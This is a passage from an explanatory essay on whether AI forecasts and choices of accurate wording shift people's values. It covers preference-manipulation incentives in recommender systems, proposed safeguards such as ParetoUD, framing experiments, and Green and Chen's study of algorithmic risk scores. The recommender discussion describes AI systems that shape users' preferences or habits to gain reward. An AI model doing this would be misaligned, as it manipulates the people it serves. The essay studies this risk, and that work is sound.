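An AI that plans only two steps ahead leaves Bob alone, so shortening the horizon can help. It rules out influence that takes longer than the AI can plan, and it can remove the incentive for influence that lowers reward at first. Carroll and colleagues also prove a result about long horizons for cases where the effects of actions are certain and the person has two possible evaluating states, with no way back from the second. If the second state offers a higher average reward in the long run, an AI that maximizes real-time reward over a long enough horizon will bring it about.

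However, a system with a short horizon can also overlook the later drawbacks of influencing users. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users lose trust in later recommendations. A system that plans one step ahead shows clickbait to a trusting user every time, whereas one that plans further ahead takes the loss of trust into account. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon might also reward a system for building an addictive habit, which takes many steps. Carroll and colleagues construct an artificial case in which influence is the best policy exactly when the horizon is an odd number of steps.

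It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. A video service might choose one video at a time by predicting how long the user will keep watching afterwards, and then retrain its predictor on the results. Carroll and colleagues argue that with accurate enough predictions, this method eventually leads to the same policy as planning the whole session. A town would face the same problem if it scored each flood report by the council's satisfaction over the following year. The AI would write one report at a time, but its training would reward it for effects up to a year later.

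### The choice of description as an action

Carroll and colleagues don't apply their model to forecasting, but it fits the river town if we treat the AI's choice of description as its action. Under the council's old weights, the levee's expected loss is 10 and relocation's is 15, so the plain report leads to the better plan. Under the new weights, the levee's expected loss is 20, so the vivid report leads to the better plan. The choice between the two accurate reports is therefore normatively ambiguous.

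Initial reward favors the plain report, even if the council would have kept its new weights after careful thought.

Under final reward, which report the AI sends depends on how the town measures the result, and facts about the river don't determine which measure to use. If the town uses these losses, the plain report scores −10 and the vivid one −15, so the AI sends the plain report. If it uses the council's satisfaction ratings from the earlier example (6 after the plain report and 9 after the vivid one), the AI sends the vivid report. If it measures how much better the chosen plan is than the rejected one, both reports score 5.

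More strangely, ParetoUD can forbid the plain report because of weights the council would acquire only if the AI sent the vivid one. Suppose that without a forecast, the council would overestimate the chance of a flood and relocate the homes. The plain report would correct the mistake, so the council would build the levee. But the levee is 5 worse than relocation under the new weights, so ParetoUD forbids the plain report. If the council would instead have built the levee without a forecast, ParetoUD forbids the vivid report, because relocation is 5 worse under the old weights. In both cases, the town ends up with the plan the council would have chosen without the AI.

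A forecast that favors the same plan under both sets of weights can pass the test. If the true chance of a flood were 5%, the levee would cost 5 under the old weights and 10 under the new ones, less than relocation in either case. The AI could then correct the council's mistake. So ParetoUD allows the AI to correct beliefs only when the contested weights don't affect which plan is better.

The test also requires a definition of inaction, which Carroll and colleagues admit can be hard to supply. Researchers studying the influence of social media have used a chronological feed, random recommendations and no platform at all as baselines. For the river town, the baseline could be no forecast or the report the town's engineer would have written, and the council might end up with different weights in each case.

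### Education and the way values change

Some people want an AI to change them. A student may hope that a tutor will teach them to enjoy mathematics, and a patient may want a therapy chatbot to change how they react to criticism. Carroll and colleagues accept that influence may be the main purpose of such systems. Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would probably often recommend inaction in practice, which makes it too conservative to be useful. In their own proposal, the AI tries to improve the person's well-being within five limits:

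- It should avoid creating lasting conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values.
- The person should endorse the result when looking back.
- It should change the person's preferences only by a limited amount and at a limited speed.
- It should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

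To limit influence, Kanwal and Tran compare a person's expected preferences with those the person would have had under a baseline policy. They cap the distance between the two at each step and the sum of these distances over time. The second cap would help with a problem Bengio and colleagues left open, in which many forecasts each shift a council's weights slightly. But both caps treat a council that has been frightened the same as one that has learned to care about its neighbors. The test of endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because a council that has come to dread floods may be grateful for the report that caused the dread. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of caps and baseline to later work, but note that a baseline without intervention is a poor guide when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

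Nora Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem*, a series of posts, that an AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. The argument, also made in Ammann's 2023 workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, has three premises: people's values are malleable, some changes in them are legitimate and others aren't, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect how those values change. If legitimacy depends on how a change comes about, this would explain why Bob and Diana seem so different even though their payoffs are the same. The payoff table leaves out that Diana may have hired the trainer and be free to dismiss it, and that Bob may not know what the recommender is doing to him.

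A council could judge a forecaster in the same way. It could ask whether members knew the AI had a choice of descriptions, whether they could request others, and whether they had time to discuss them before voting. These questions are easier to answer than whether 2 is the correct weight for a flooded home. But an open process doesn't guarantee a neutral result, because an AI that let the council request any description could still affect the council's weights through the one it offered first.

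AI systems trained on people's moral judgments face a related problem, because those judgments can change from one occasion to another. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that the AI should follow a person's later decisions if they reflect more careful thought. If the change comes from failing to consider all the information, it may be better to ignore it. Comparing the earlier and later answers doesn't show why the person changed, so the designer has to find out.

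### Preferences about influence, and earlier and later selves

People also have preferences about how their preferences change. Kanwal and Tran credit this idea of "meta-preferences" to Matija Franklin, Hal Ashton and colleagues, who called in 2022 for multidisciplinary research on preference change. Alice's first request is a simple example, since she tells the assistant not to give in to a preference she expects to have later. Before seeing a forecast, the council could likewise decide that it wants maps and damage figures but no films of flooded kitchens.

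Carroll and colleagues' model can represent such wishes only indirectly, through a person's rewards for what the AI does. They suggest extending it so that reward functions can also score the change from one reward function to another. The model could then represent Bob's objection to becoming a conspiracy theorist, as well as his objection to seeing conspiracy theories.

Meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, can change too. After reading a vivid report, the council may regret its rule against films, just as Alice later wants to withdraw her instruction. The economist David George argued in 2001 that meta-preferences usually stay the same when ordinary preferences change, and so can serve as a standard for judging those changes. This may hold for someone who takes up smoking and still wishes not to want cigarettes, but it is less likely to hold for Bob, who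 is glad to have become a conspiracy theorist.

According to Carroll and colleagues, the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it made them better off. Bob's conversion would pass this test. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replied in 2022 that a manipulated person's approval can be misleading, and suggested asking whether the person approves both before and after. ParetoUD extends this idea to long series of actions. Pettigrew's version is less strict than ParetoUD because it uses the person's overall judgment, which gives some weight to how they feel at other times. When tired, Diana might dislike a nudge but still judge, all things considered, that the trainer should give her one.

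Pettigrew's more general proposal, from 2019, is to base decisions on a weighted average of the values of one's past, present and future selves. Suppose the council has read the vivid report and gives its old weights a share q in the decision, with the rest going to its new ones. The levee then has a cost of

10q + 20(1 − q)

and relocation still costs 15. The council should build the levee if q is more than one half, and relocate the homes if it is less. Equal shares produce an exact tie. The average is a reasonable compromise between two selves that both have a claim, but here the choice of shares decides everything.

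Carroll and colleagues point out that it is unclear how anyone should choose these shares, and that a person who reassesses them at every decision may make inconsistent plans. A forecaster makes the choice harder, because the self with the new weights exists only if the AI sends the vivid report. The town could fix the shares in advance. It might also give less weight to values that the AI's descriptions had produced, but it would need to know which values those were.

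## Psychology experiments on how outcomes are described

Psychologists test how descriptions affect people by giving comparable groups different descriptions of the same outcomes and comparing their answers. A framing effect is a change in choice or valuation caused by describing the same outcomes in different words or numbers. Most of these experiments involve no AI. The psychologists usually state the odds, so both groups start from the same forecast.

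### The disease problem

In the best-known experiment, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that experts expected to kill 600 people. The students chose between two programs. One group read about lives saved and the other about deaths.

| Version | Sure program | Chose it | Risky program | Chose it |
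|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved | 72% | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are | 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people will die | 22% | 1/3 chance that none die, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 78% |

Both versions offer the same programs, because if 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die. The risky program also saves 200 people on average. Yet the share choosing the sure program was 50 percentage points lower when the outcomes were described as deaths. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in other groups, including university faculty and physicians.

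Kahneman and Tversky used prospect theory, their account of how people make risky choices, to explain why people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as lives saved or as deaths. The theory says that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional gain or loss matters less than the one before. As an illustration, if saving n lives had a value of √n, saving 200 people for certain would be worth √200, or about 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 would be worth a third of √600, or about 8.2. If people counted deaths instead, and n deaths had a value of −√n, the sure program, in which 400 people die, would have a value of −20. The risky program, with a two-thirds chance that 600 die, would have a value of about −16.3. The same person should therefore prefer the sure program when the outcomes are described as lives saved and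 the risky program when they are described as deaths.

The wording changes the reference point. People who read about lives saved judge outcomes as improvements on 600 deaths, while people who read about deaths compare them with no deaths. Both groups may care equally about a human life, but the assumption behind the split still fails because the value they put on an outcome depends on which accurate message they received.

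A forecaster can also choose whether to state the odds as a whole or in stages. Tversky and Kahneman offered 85 people a game with a 75% chance of ending at once with no prize. Before the game began, people had to choose whether they would take a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45 if they reached the second stage, and 74% chose the $30. When another 81 people saw the same game as a choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, only 42% chose the $30. The first version made the $30 look certain, although people would get it only if they reached the second stage.

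Tversky and Kahneman cite an unpublished study of a hypothetical vaccine that would cut the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine more attractive when it was described as giving complete protection against one of two equally likely virus strains than when it was described as working half the time. An AI could likewise describe a levee as giving complete protection against river floods but none against storm water, or as halving the overall risk of flooding. Both descriptions would be accurate if half the floods came from each source.

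### Survival and mortality in lung cancer

A doctor describing a treatment faces the same choice of words. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil and colleagues asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some saw the probability of living and others saw the probability of dying.

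Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 paper on invariance gives some of the results of an experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation. Surgery carried a greater immediate risk but a better chance of long-term survival. Of 100 people who had surgery, 90 survived the operation and 34 were alive after five years. All 100 survived radiation treatment, but only 22 were alive after five years. Among people who saw these outcomes as survival figures, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who saw them as mortality figures. One explanation is that reducing the risk of dying during treatment from 10% to 0% makes a stronger impression than raising the chance of surviving it from 90% to 100%.

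All three groups found surgery more attractive when the figures described survival. They also found it more attractive when they saw life expectancy instead of the chance of being alive at various times, and when the researchers named the treatments. The last two results are less clear evidence that wording changes values, because an average life expectancy leaves out how many people die early, and naming surgery brings in whatever a person already believes about it.

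The participants were imagining an illness, so the study doesn't show that the wording would have the same effect on someone about to have an operation.

### Types of framing and the size of their effects

Researchers use the word "framing" for several different things. *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) proposed three categories to reduce the confusion. In risky-choice framing, people choose between options with different levels of risk, as in the disease problem. In attribute framing, they evaluate one thing by a single property, such as the fat content of ground beef labelled "75% lean" or "25% fat". Goal framing is used to persuade people, as when a leaflet describes either the benefits of checking for breast cancer or the dangers of not checking.

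Attribute framing comes closest to a direct test of valuations, since people can rate a product such as beef without weighing any risks. Goal framing can arise even when an AI only makes forecasts, because comparing two plans requires using one as the baseline. The AI can report what a town gains by building a levee or what it loses by not building one.

Researchers often measure these effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. The original disease problem had a d of about 1.1. Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of 136 papers on risky decisions, with nearly 30,000 participants, found an average d of about 0.3. Teams in the Many Labs project repeated 13 well-known experiments on 36 samples of people. In 2014, they reported a d of about 0.6 for the disease problem, from more than 6,000 participants.

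If half of people choose the sure program on average across the two wordings, a d of 0.6 means that about 63% choose it under one wording and 37% under the other, a gap of 26 points. A d of 0.3 means a gap of about 14 points. The effect in the disease problem is easy to reproduce, but it is about half as large as the original experiment suggested, and the average framing effect is even smaller.

The average also combines very different studies. Heilman and Miclea list several that found no effect, and suggest that the results may conflict because researchers have treated framing as a single phenomenon. Most experiments also compare groups, so a gap of 26 points implies that at least 26% of people would have chosen differently after reading the other version, but it doesn't identify them. Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2002) therefore gave 102 people both versions of all three types, in two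 sessions a week apart, to calculate a framing score for each person.

### Whether "200" means exactly 200

The psychologist David Mandel objects that the two versions of the disease problem may not be equivalent. In ordinary English, "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" can mean that at least 400 will die. Suppose readers expect the sure program to save 240 people in the first version and to let 440 die in the second, which leaves 160 alive. The risky program saves 200 on average in both versions. Someone who wants to save as many people as possible should choose the sure program in the first version and the risky one in the second. The wording would have changed this person's beliefs about the programs without changing their values.

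In experiments published in 2014, Mandel found that most participants did read the number as "at least". When the descriptions said "exactly 200" and "exactly 400", the framing effect disappeared. But Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson had repeated the disease problem with the word "exactly" in 2013 and still found a strong effect. Chick, Reyna and Corbin reported in 2016 that the effect also persisted when they removed the ambiguity in other ways. Mandel's explanation probably holds for some people's choices, but it can't account for all of these results.

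The problem also describes one program more fully than the other. For the sure program, it mentions the 200 people who live but omits the 400 who die, while for the risky program it gives both possible results. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* tested 81 variants on samples of 906 and 521 people. The usual pattern can grow, vanish or reverse depending on whether the descriptions give only the good news, only the bad news or both. But a considerable difference remained when the researchers balanced the descriptions, so the mismatch explained only part of the effect.

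These findings give forecasters a reason to describe outcomes completely. "Exactly 200 people will live and exactly 400 will die" is harder to misread than either half alone. But people rarely write forecasts this way, and a reader who misreads "200 people will live" as "at least 200 people will live" may make the wrong choice.

### What a choice of words reveals

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that a speaker's choice between two logically equivalent statements can convey information. People tend to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full and "half full" if it used to be empty, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that someone has been drinking from it. In experiments, speakers' choices followed this pattern, and listeners drew the corresponding conclusions.

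Suppose a doctor says that 10% of patients die in an operation. A patient may infer that this rate is higher than expected, because doctors talk about deaths when the risk is worth worrying about. If the patient then chooses differently, the change could reflect a new belief about the operation, drawn from the wording. This explanation works especially well for attribute framing. A manager who hears that a research team failed in 20 of 50 projects, instead of succeeding in 30, may infer that most teams do better.

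This inference could be mistaken when the forecast comes from an AI. If a town's software always reports the number of flooded homes because a programmer chose that format years ago, the council can't tell from the wording whether the present risk is unusual, but it might still read the wording as a warning. Researchers could test for this by telling some readers that a coin toss determined the wording. If the wording affected those readers less than the others, the others were probably treating it as information.

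Neither objection undermines the practical finding that accurate descriptions in ordinary language can lead people to different choices, but both weaken the inference that a different choice reflects a different value. Of the three types, risky-choice framing provides the best evidence of an effect that remains after researchers clarify the numbers, but it mainly shows a change in how people treat risk.

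### Preferences formed during the question

Psychologists who study these effects often conclude that people construct many of their preferences while answering. The strongest early evidence came from a 1971 study in which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people a choice between a bet with a good chance of a small prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Many chose the first bet but then set a higher price on the second. If they had looked up a stored value for each bet, the two answers should have agreed. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

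The experiments with prices and choices are evidence about how people arrive at an answer, but they don't imply that every answer is arbitrary. Nearly everyone prefers more money to less, however the researcher asks. Tversky and Kahneman describe framing effects as large and systematic "although by no means universal". Preferences are most likely to depend on how the question is asked when people have to weigh one unfamiliar outcome against another, such as a flooded home against a broken-up neighborhood.

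How people construct a preference also depends on their skill with numbers. In Peters and Levin's *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect* (2008), people rated how attractive each option was and also chose between them. The ratings accounted almost completely for the choices of highly numerate people. The wording had a large additional effect on the choices of less numerate people. It could still have affected highly numerate people's choices by influencing their ratings.

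Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people could choose between conflicting frames by asking "What will I feel then?" rather than "What do I want now?" and adopting the description that best represents the eventual experience. A town could ask families who had been through a flood, and families who had moved away from the river, how their lives had gone. An AI could include such reports in its forecast.

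However, a description can also change the experience. People may mind a loss less if they think of it as something given up in return for a benefit, so relocated families might be happier if their town had always described relocation as an investment in safety. Their reports would then partly reflect the town's earlier choice of words. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that in such cases "the adoption of a decision frame is an ethically significant act".

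### Liking what a forecast calls likely

Even if an AI reports only a probability to avoid framing effects, the probability itself may change how much people like the outcome. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. People may also do the opposite and find merits in something unpleasant that they expect to happen.

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested both reactions in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. They approached 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each person read one of five forecasts, supposedly from experts with an excellent record. The forecasts ranged from a 51–43 victory for Al Gore, through a tie, to a 51–43 victory for George W. Bush. People then rated on a nine-point scale how desirable each man's presidency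 would be.

As Bush's predicted share rose, Republicans rated a Bush presidency as more desirable. They also rated a Gore presidency as more desirable as Gore's prospects improved, although they still much preferred Bush. Democrats' ratings of Gore also rose with his prospects. Their ratings of Bush rose with Bush's prospects too, but that result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The forecast had no detectable effect on the ratings of people without a party preference, which fits Kay and colleagues' theory that people adjust to an expected outcome only if they care about it.

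Earlier surveys had found that people like the outcomes they expect, but couldn't show whether the liking or the expectation came first. Kay and colleagues manipulated the forecasts, so wishful thinking can't explain the pattern. The election study had a different weakness. A forecast of votes also indicates what other people think, so participants may have been following the majority.

The second study avoided this by using a decision that voters had no part in. In it, 203 Stanford students were told that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition fees over the next three years. The change was an increase or a decrease, and either large or small. Students rated its desirability on a 15-point scale. A large increase seemed less undesirable when it was more likely, and a large decrease seemed less attractive when it was less likely. Ratings of small changes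 showed no such trend.

These shifts appeared even though the stated odds had only a modest effect on how likely people thought the change was. In a separate group of 183 students, the average likelihood rating rose from 4.3 to 6.0 on a nine-point scale as the stated chance rose from 20% to 80%.

The tuition study still doesn't fully separate beliefs from values. Students read that the trustees' estimate was based on national trends and Stanford's economic situation. Those told that a large increase was 80% likely could have inferred that the university needed the money, and those told that a large cut was unlikely could have inferred that Stanford couldn't afford one. Those beliefs might then have affected their ratings. A better test would give everyone the same reasons for the change and vary only its probability, perhaps with a visible lottery.

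### From expected to real

The psychologist Kristin Laurin's *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) reports three field studies of what happens when something people expect becomes real. In the first, Laurin asked San Franciscans about a ban on the sale of plastic water bottles. The 50 people who answered in the week after the ban took effect were more positive about it than the 29 who answered the day before, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. The comparison is weak because the groups were small and made up of different people.

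The second study followed 248 smokers in Ontario, which was about to ban smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018) explains that smokers surveyed again after the ban remembered having done less of their smoking in these places than they had first reported. Those surveyed again just before the ban gave about the same answer as they had the first time. The smokers may have been trying to persuade themselves that the ban would affect them little. But the study measured their memories of where they smoked, not how much they valued smoking on a patio.

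In Laurin's preregistered third study, 621 Americans gave their opinions of Donald Trump's presidency twice before his January 2017 inauguration and once just after. Opinions improved after the inauguration, even among people who had wanted another candidate or thought Trump had performed badly at the ceremony. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that the change didn't depend on whether people said they had recently learned something that altered their view. That makes new information a less likely explanation, though people don't always know what has influenced them.

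*Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (2025) offers another explanation for why policies become more popular once they begin. It attributes early opposition to reactance, the resistance people feel when something threatens their freedom. Boehm, in *Understanding and reducing opposition to system-level policies*, summarizes evidence from surveys of 49,674 people and six preregistered experiments with 4,629. People objected more to policies such as carbon taxes and vaccination mandates before they took effect than afterward. Before a change, they focused on what they would personally lose, and drawing attention to the benefits for society reduced their resistance.

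Laurin's smokers may have talked themselves into liking what they were stuck with, which would make their later approval a distortion. But if they were opposed at first because they thought only about losses, their later view may be the more balanced one. The two accounts also have different implications for forecasts. According to Kay and colleagues, announcing that a policy is likely should already make people more favorable to it, but reactance could make them less so.

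This evidence applies most directly to forecasts of what the river town will decide, because Kay and colleagues studied outcomes that participants couldn't control. A council that hears there is a 10% chance of a flood can still act to prevent it, so it has less reason to get used to the idea. Residents who hear that the council will probably relocate them are in much the same position as the students who expected a tuition increase. An AI that published such a forecast might raise approval of relocation before anyone had explained the plan.

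### Ways to reduce the effects

People stop making some mistakes when a forecaster does the arithmetic for them. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices at the same time, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of these people, 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss, while 3% chose the risky gain and the sure loss. The second pair is better because it gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, while the first gives the same chances of winning $240 or losing $760. When another 86 people saw the combined figures, all of them chose the better pair.

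Real money made little difference. In a version with smaller amounts, one participant in ten played for the actual payoffs, and 60% still chose the inferior pair.

Seeing both versions of a question is less helpful when neither has an obvious advantage. People who compare the two disease problems may realize that they have contradicted themselves without knowing which answer to give up. Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir reported in 2003 that people who enjoy thinking hard were more consistent than others when they answered both versions. But when they saw only one version, its wording influenced them as much as it influenced others. More thought seems to help people be consistent when they can see the inconsistency, but it doesn't alert them to a frame they haven't seen.

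Asking people to explain their choices doesn't always remove the framing effect. The effect disappeared in a 1991 experiment by Paul Miller and Nancy Fagley, but LeBoeuf and Shafir found no such benefit. Expertise doesn't reliably protect people either. The 424 physicians in McNeil and colleagues' study were influenced by whether outcomes were described with survival or mortality figures, just as the patients were.

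In 2010, Rocio Garcia-Retamero and Mirta Galesic found that visual displays of a surgical risk reduced or removed the effect of describing it as survival or death, particularly for people who had trouble with numbers but could read graphs. A grid of 1,000 small figures with nine shaded shows the deaths and the survivors at the same time. Such a grid works best for a single risk, and it can't show how much the loss of a neighborhood matters.

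### Patient decision aids

Medicine has long divided decisions in a similar way. Doctors estimate what each treatment would do, and patients decide which risks and benefits matter most to them. Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites designed to support this by describing the options and the chances of each result. They often include an exercise in which patients rate how much they care about things like pain, independence or a longer life.

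The International Patient Decision Aid Standards, which researchers, doctors and patients developed and then published in 2006, include rules for presenting forecasts. An aid should give the number of people affected out of a defined group over a stated period, and use the same scale for every option. It should show both survival and death rates, and describe good and bad features in equal detail. These rules address several of the problems found in the experiments.

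In experiments published in 2005, Angela Fagerlin, Catharine Wang and Peter Ubel asked people to choose a treatment for a hypothetical heart condition. Everyone received statistics about the treatments, but the mix of successes and failures in the patients' stories they read still affected their choices. The stories had less influence when the statistics were shown as a picture.

Patients also accept some forecasts more readily than others. *How outcome prediction could affect patient decision making in knee replacements* interviewed people about predictions of how well knee surgery would work for them. Those who had already had a replacement were willing to let a prediction of a good outcome raise their confidence, but didn't want to lower their expectations after a prediction of a poor one. An accurate forecast can therefore fail to correct a patient's beliefs before it could affect their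 values. The interviews show that this reaction occurs, though not how common it is.

The largest assessment of decision aids is a 2024 review by Dawn Stacey and colleagues, published by Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence. It covered 209 trials with more than 107,000 participants. Compared with usual care, decision aids raised scores on knowledge tests by about 12 points out of 100. People who used them were almost twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks, and felt clearer about what mattered to them. Across 21 trials, they were also about 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values.

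This is good evidence that forecasts can help people make decisions, and a reason not to exaggerate the results of the framing experiments. But a match between people's values and their choices doesn't show that the aid left those values unchanged. Suppose a patient who wasn't very worried about surgery watches a video about recovery, comes to dread surgery, and chooses radiation. A questionnaire completed afterward will show a strong dislike of surgery and a matching choice. If a different but equally accurate video had left the patient unworried and in favor of surgery, the questionnaire would also have shown a match.

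The score could also rise because patients adjust their stated values to suit a choice they have already made. Many trials also count a choice as a success only if the patient knows enough about the options, so better knowledge can raise the score even if the fit between values and choices stays the same.

A trial would test the assumption behind the split more directly if it randomly assigned patients to different accurate versions of an aid and then compared how the groups weighed the possible results.

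## Experiments with people who see an algorithm's forecast before judging

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether algorithms that only forecast a risk also change how heavily people weigh it when making decisions. The researchers showed an algorithm's estimate of the risk to some participants and not to others, then compared the two groups. Supporters of such algorithms in government assume that a score improves an official's estimate of risk without changing the official's priorities.

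### Estimating a risk and weighing it

Green and Chen divide a decision into two stages. A person first estimates the risk of a bad outcome from the facts of a case, then weighs that risk against everything else that matters. They chose two settings where the weighing is difficult. Before a trial, a court can jail a defendant to prevent them from fleeing or committing a crime, or release them to protect their liberty and spare their family hardship. A government that lends money for home improvements can turn down risky applicants, but it offers the loans to help people with low incomes who can't get affordable ones from a bank.

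Decisions alone can't show whether a forecast changed people's estimates of risk or how they weighed that risk. Green and Chen therefore asked some people to estimate the risk and others to decide, using the same cases. They didn't ask each person to do both because a question about risk would have made everyone think about risk, including the people who saw no score.

The researchers built one algorithm from the records of 47,141 felony defendants and another from those of 45,218 borrowers. Participants could see the algorithms' estimates for 300 people from each set of records. These were the chance that a defendant would miss the trial or be arrested before it, or that a borrower would default, given in steps of 10%. The algorithms made no recommendations.

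The 2,140 participants were laypeople in the United States who did the task for pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. About half worked on bail and half on loans. In each setting, the experiment randomly assigned participants to see the forecasts or not, and to estimate risks (a quarter of them) or make decisions (three quarters). Those who estimated risks could earn a bonus for accuracy.

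For each defendant or applicant, Green and Chen averaged the estimates of the people who had seen the forecast, and separately the estimates of those who hadn't. They took each average as the risk perceived by the deciders who had seen the same information. They then fitted this equation, along with terms for differences between participants, between cases and between early and late decisions:

log-odds of refusal = a + b × risk + c × forecast + d × risk × forecast

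A refusal means jailing the defendant or rejecting the loan. Risk is measured in units of 10 percentage points, and "forecast" is 1 for people who saw the algorithm's number and 0 for everyone else. If forecasts change only people's estimates, c and d should both be 0. If c alone is positive, people who see a forecast refuse more often at every level of risk. If d is positive, their refusals increase more steeply with risk.

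### More weight on risk

The forecasts raised the average accuracy of the estimates from 0.72 to 0.75 for defendants and from 0.75 to 0.83 for loan applicants, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average estimate of risk fell from 40.6% to 38.9% for defendants and from 38.5% to 24.3% for loan applicants.

They also changed the relationship between estimates and decisions. In the bail setting, d was positive. Each additional 10 points of risk multiplied the odds of jail by 1.82 for people without a forecast and by 2.39 for people with one. In the loan setting, c was positive, and people who saw a forecast had about twice the odds of rejecting an applicant at the same estimated risk. The fitted equations give these chances of refusal:

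| Estimated risk | Jail, no forecast | Jail, with forecast | Loan rejected, no forecast | Loan rejected, with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | 23.9% | 45.8% |
| 70% | 81.0% | 89.8% | 50.8% | 75.3% |

People who saw forecasts were more lenient toward low-risk defendants and harsher toward high-risk ones, but they were harsher toward all loan applicants. Green and Chen don't know why the results differed. They suggest that people already consider risk when they think about bail, so the forecast strengthened that habit, while in loan decisions it made risk a new concern.

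They then simulated decisions about more than 4,000 other people in each setting, comparing forecasts that changed both people's estimates and how they weighed them with forecasts that changed only the estimates. In the bail simulation, the gap between the shares of Black and white defendants in jail was 7.5 percentage points when both changed and 5.6 when only the estimates did. The paper's abstract reports this as a 1.9% increase in racial disparity, but the difference is 1.9 percentage points, a relative increase of about a third. The change in weighing kept more defendants of both races out of jail, but it lowered the jail rate by 4.9 points for white defendants and only 3.0 for Black defendants.

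In the loan simulation, participants' new way of weighing risk raised the rejection rate from 14.9% to 23.2%. The abstract describes this as an 8.3% reduction in government aid, which is again a difference in percentage points. Rejections rose by more than half, while the number of loans granted fell by about a tenth. Without the algorithm, the simulated rejection rate was 22.2%, so the algorithm raised it by 1 point overall. Most of the 8.3-point increase is a lost benefit, because the lower and more accurate estimates should have led people to grant more loans.

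The deciders didn't seem to notice that they were weighing risk differently. At the end, each divided 100 points among four considerations to show how much a judge or loan officer should value each. People who had seen no forecasts gave an average of 41.0 points to an applicant's likelihood of repaying a loan, and people who had seen forecasts gave it 39.3. That difference was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in the other priorities. The people who had seen forecasts expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

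The weights implied by people's decisions therefore changed, but the weights they endorsed did not. Similarly, a council might say it gives a flooded home a weight of 1 but vote as though the weight were 2. Whether its values have changed depends on whether we define them by its statements or its votes, but an AI that learned from the votes would learn a weight of 2.

### Other explanations for the change

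The loan result depends on the assumption that the deciders lowered their estimates of risk as much as the estimators did. Only the estimators earned money for accuracy, so the deciders had less reason to adopt the algorithm's figure. If the deciders still thought the average applicant was a 38.5% risk, they would have rejected about as many people as before. The rejection rate did stay about the same, at 22.1% without forecasts and 23.1% with them. The equation would then show a change in the weight they gave to risk, when they had in fact kept their old estimates.

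Green and Chen consider this explanation implausible. Almost half of the applicants whose estimated risk fell were rejected more often, and Green and Chen argue that the explanation would require the deciders' risk estimates for these applicants to have risen while the estimators' fell. But if the deciders had ignored the forecasts, chance alone would have raised rejections for about half of the applicants. A better reply is that the applicants whose estimated risk fell furthest also fared better than the others in the decisions, so the deciders must have made some use of the forecasts. The deciders may still have used the forecasts to rank applicants without accepting how low the risks were, in which case the true change in weight was smaller than the equation implies.

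This objection is weaker for bail, where the average estimate fell by less than 2 points. But the bail curve could have become steeper for a statistical reason. People who see the same forecast may give more similar estimates, which would make the average estimate a better guide to what each participant thought. Decisions would then follow the average estimate more closely even if nobody cared more about risk. Greater confidence in the estimates could have a similar effect, but participants who saw forecasts didn't report feeling more confident.

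The forecast may also have changed participants' beliefs about what the job required. A loan officer whose agency supplies a forecast of default with every application might reasonably infer that the agency wants fewer defaults. The instructions described the loan program's other aims to everyone, but only the risk of default had a number beside each case.

Given these explanations, the bail result is fair evidence of a change in how people weigh risk, and the loan result is weaker evidence of a larger change. Both results show the effect of adding a forecast where there was none, because Green and Chen didn't compare two accurate ways of presenting the same risk. These shifts could occur even if the equation behind the split held for every pair of reports about an applicant. The algorithm's designers chose which consequence to forecast. They could also have forecast how much a new roof would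 help the family or the neighborhood, and people who saw both numbers might have weighed them differently.

### Judges and a hypothetical sentence

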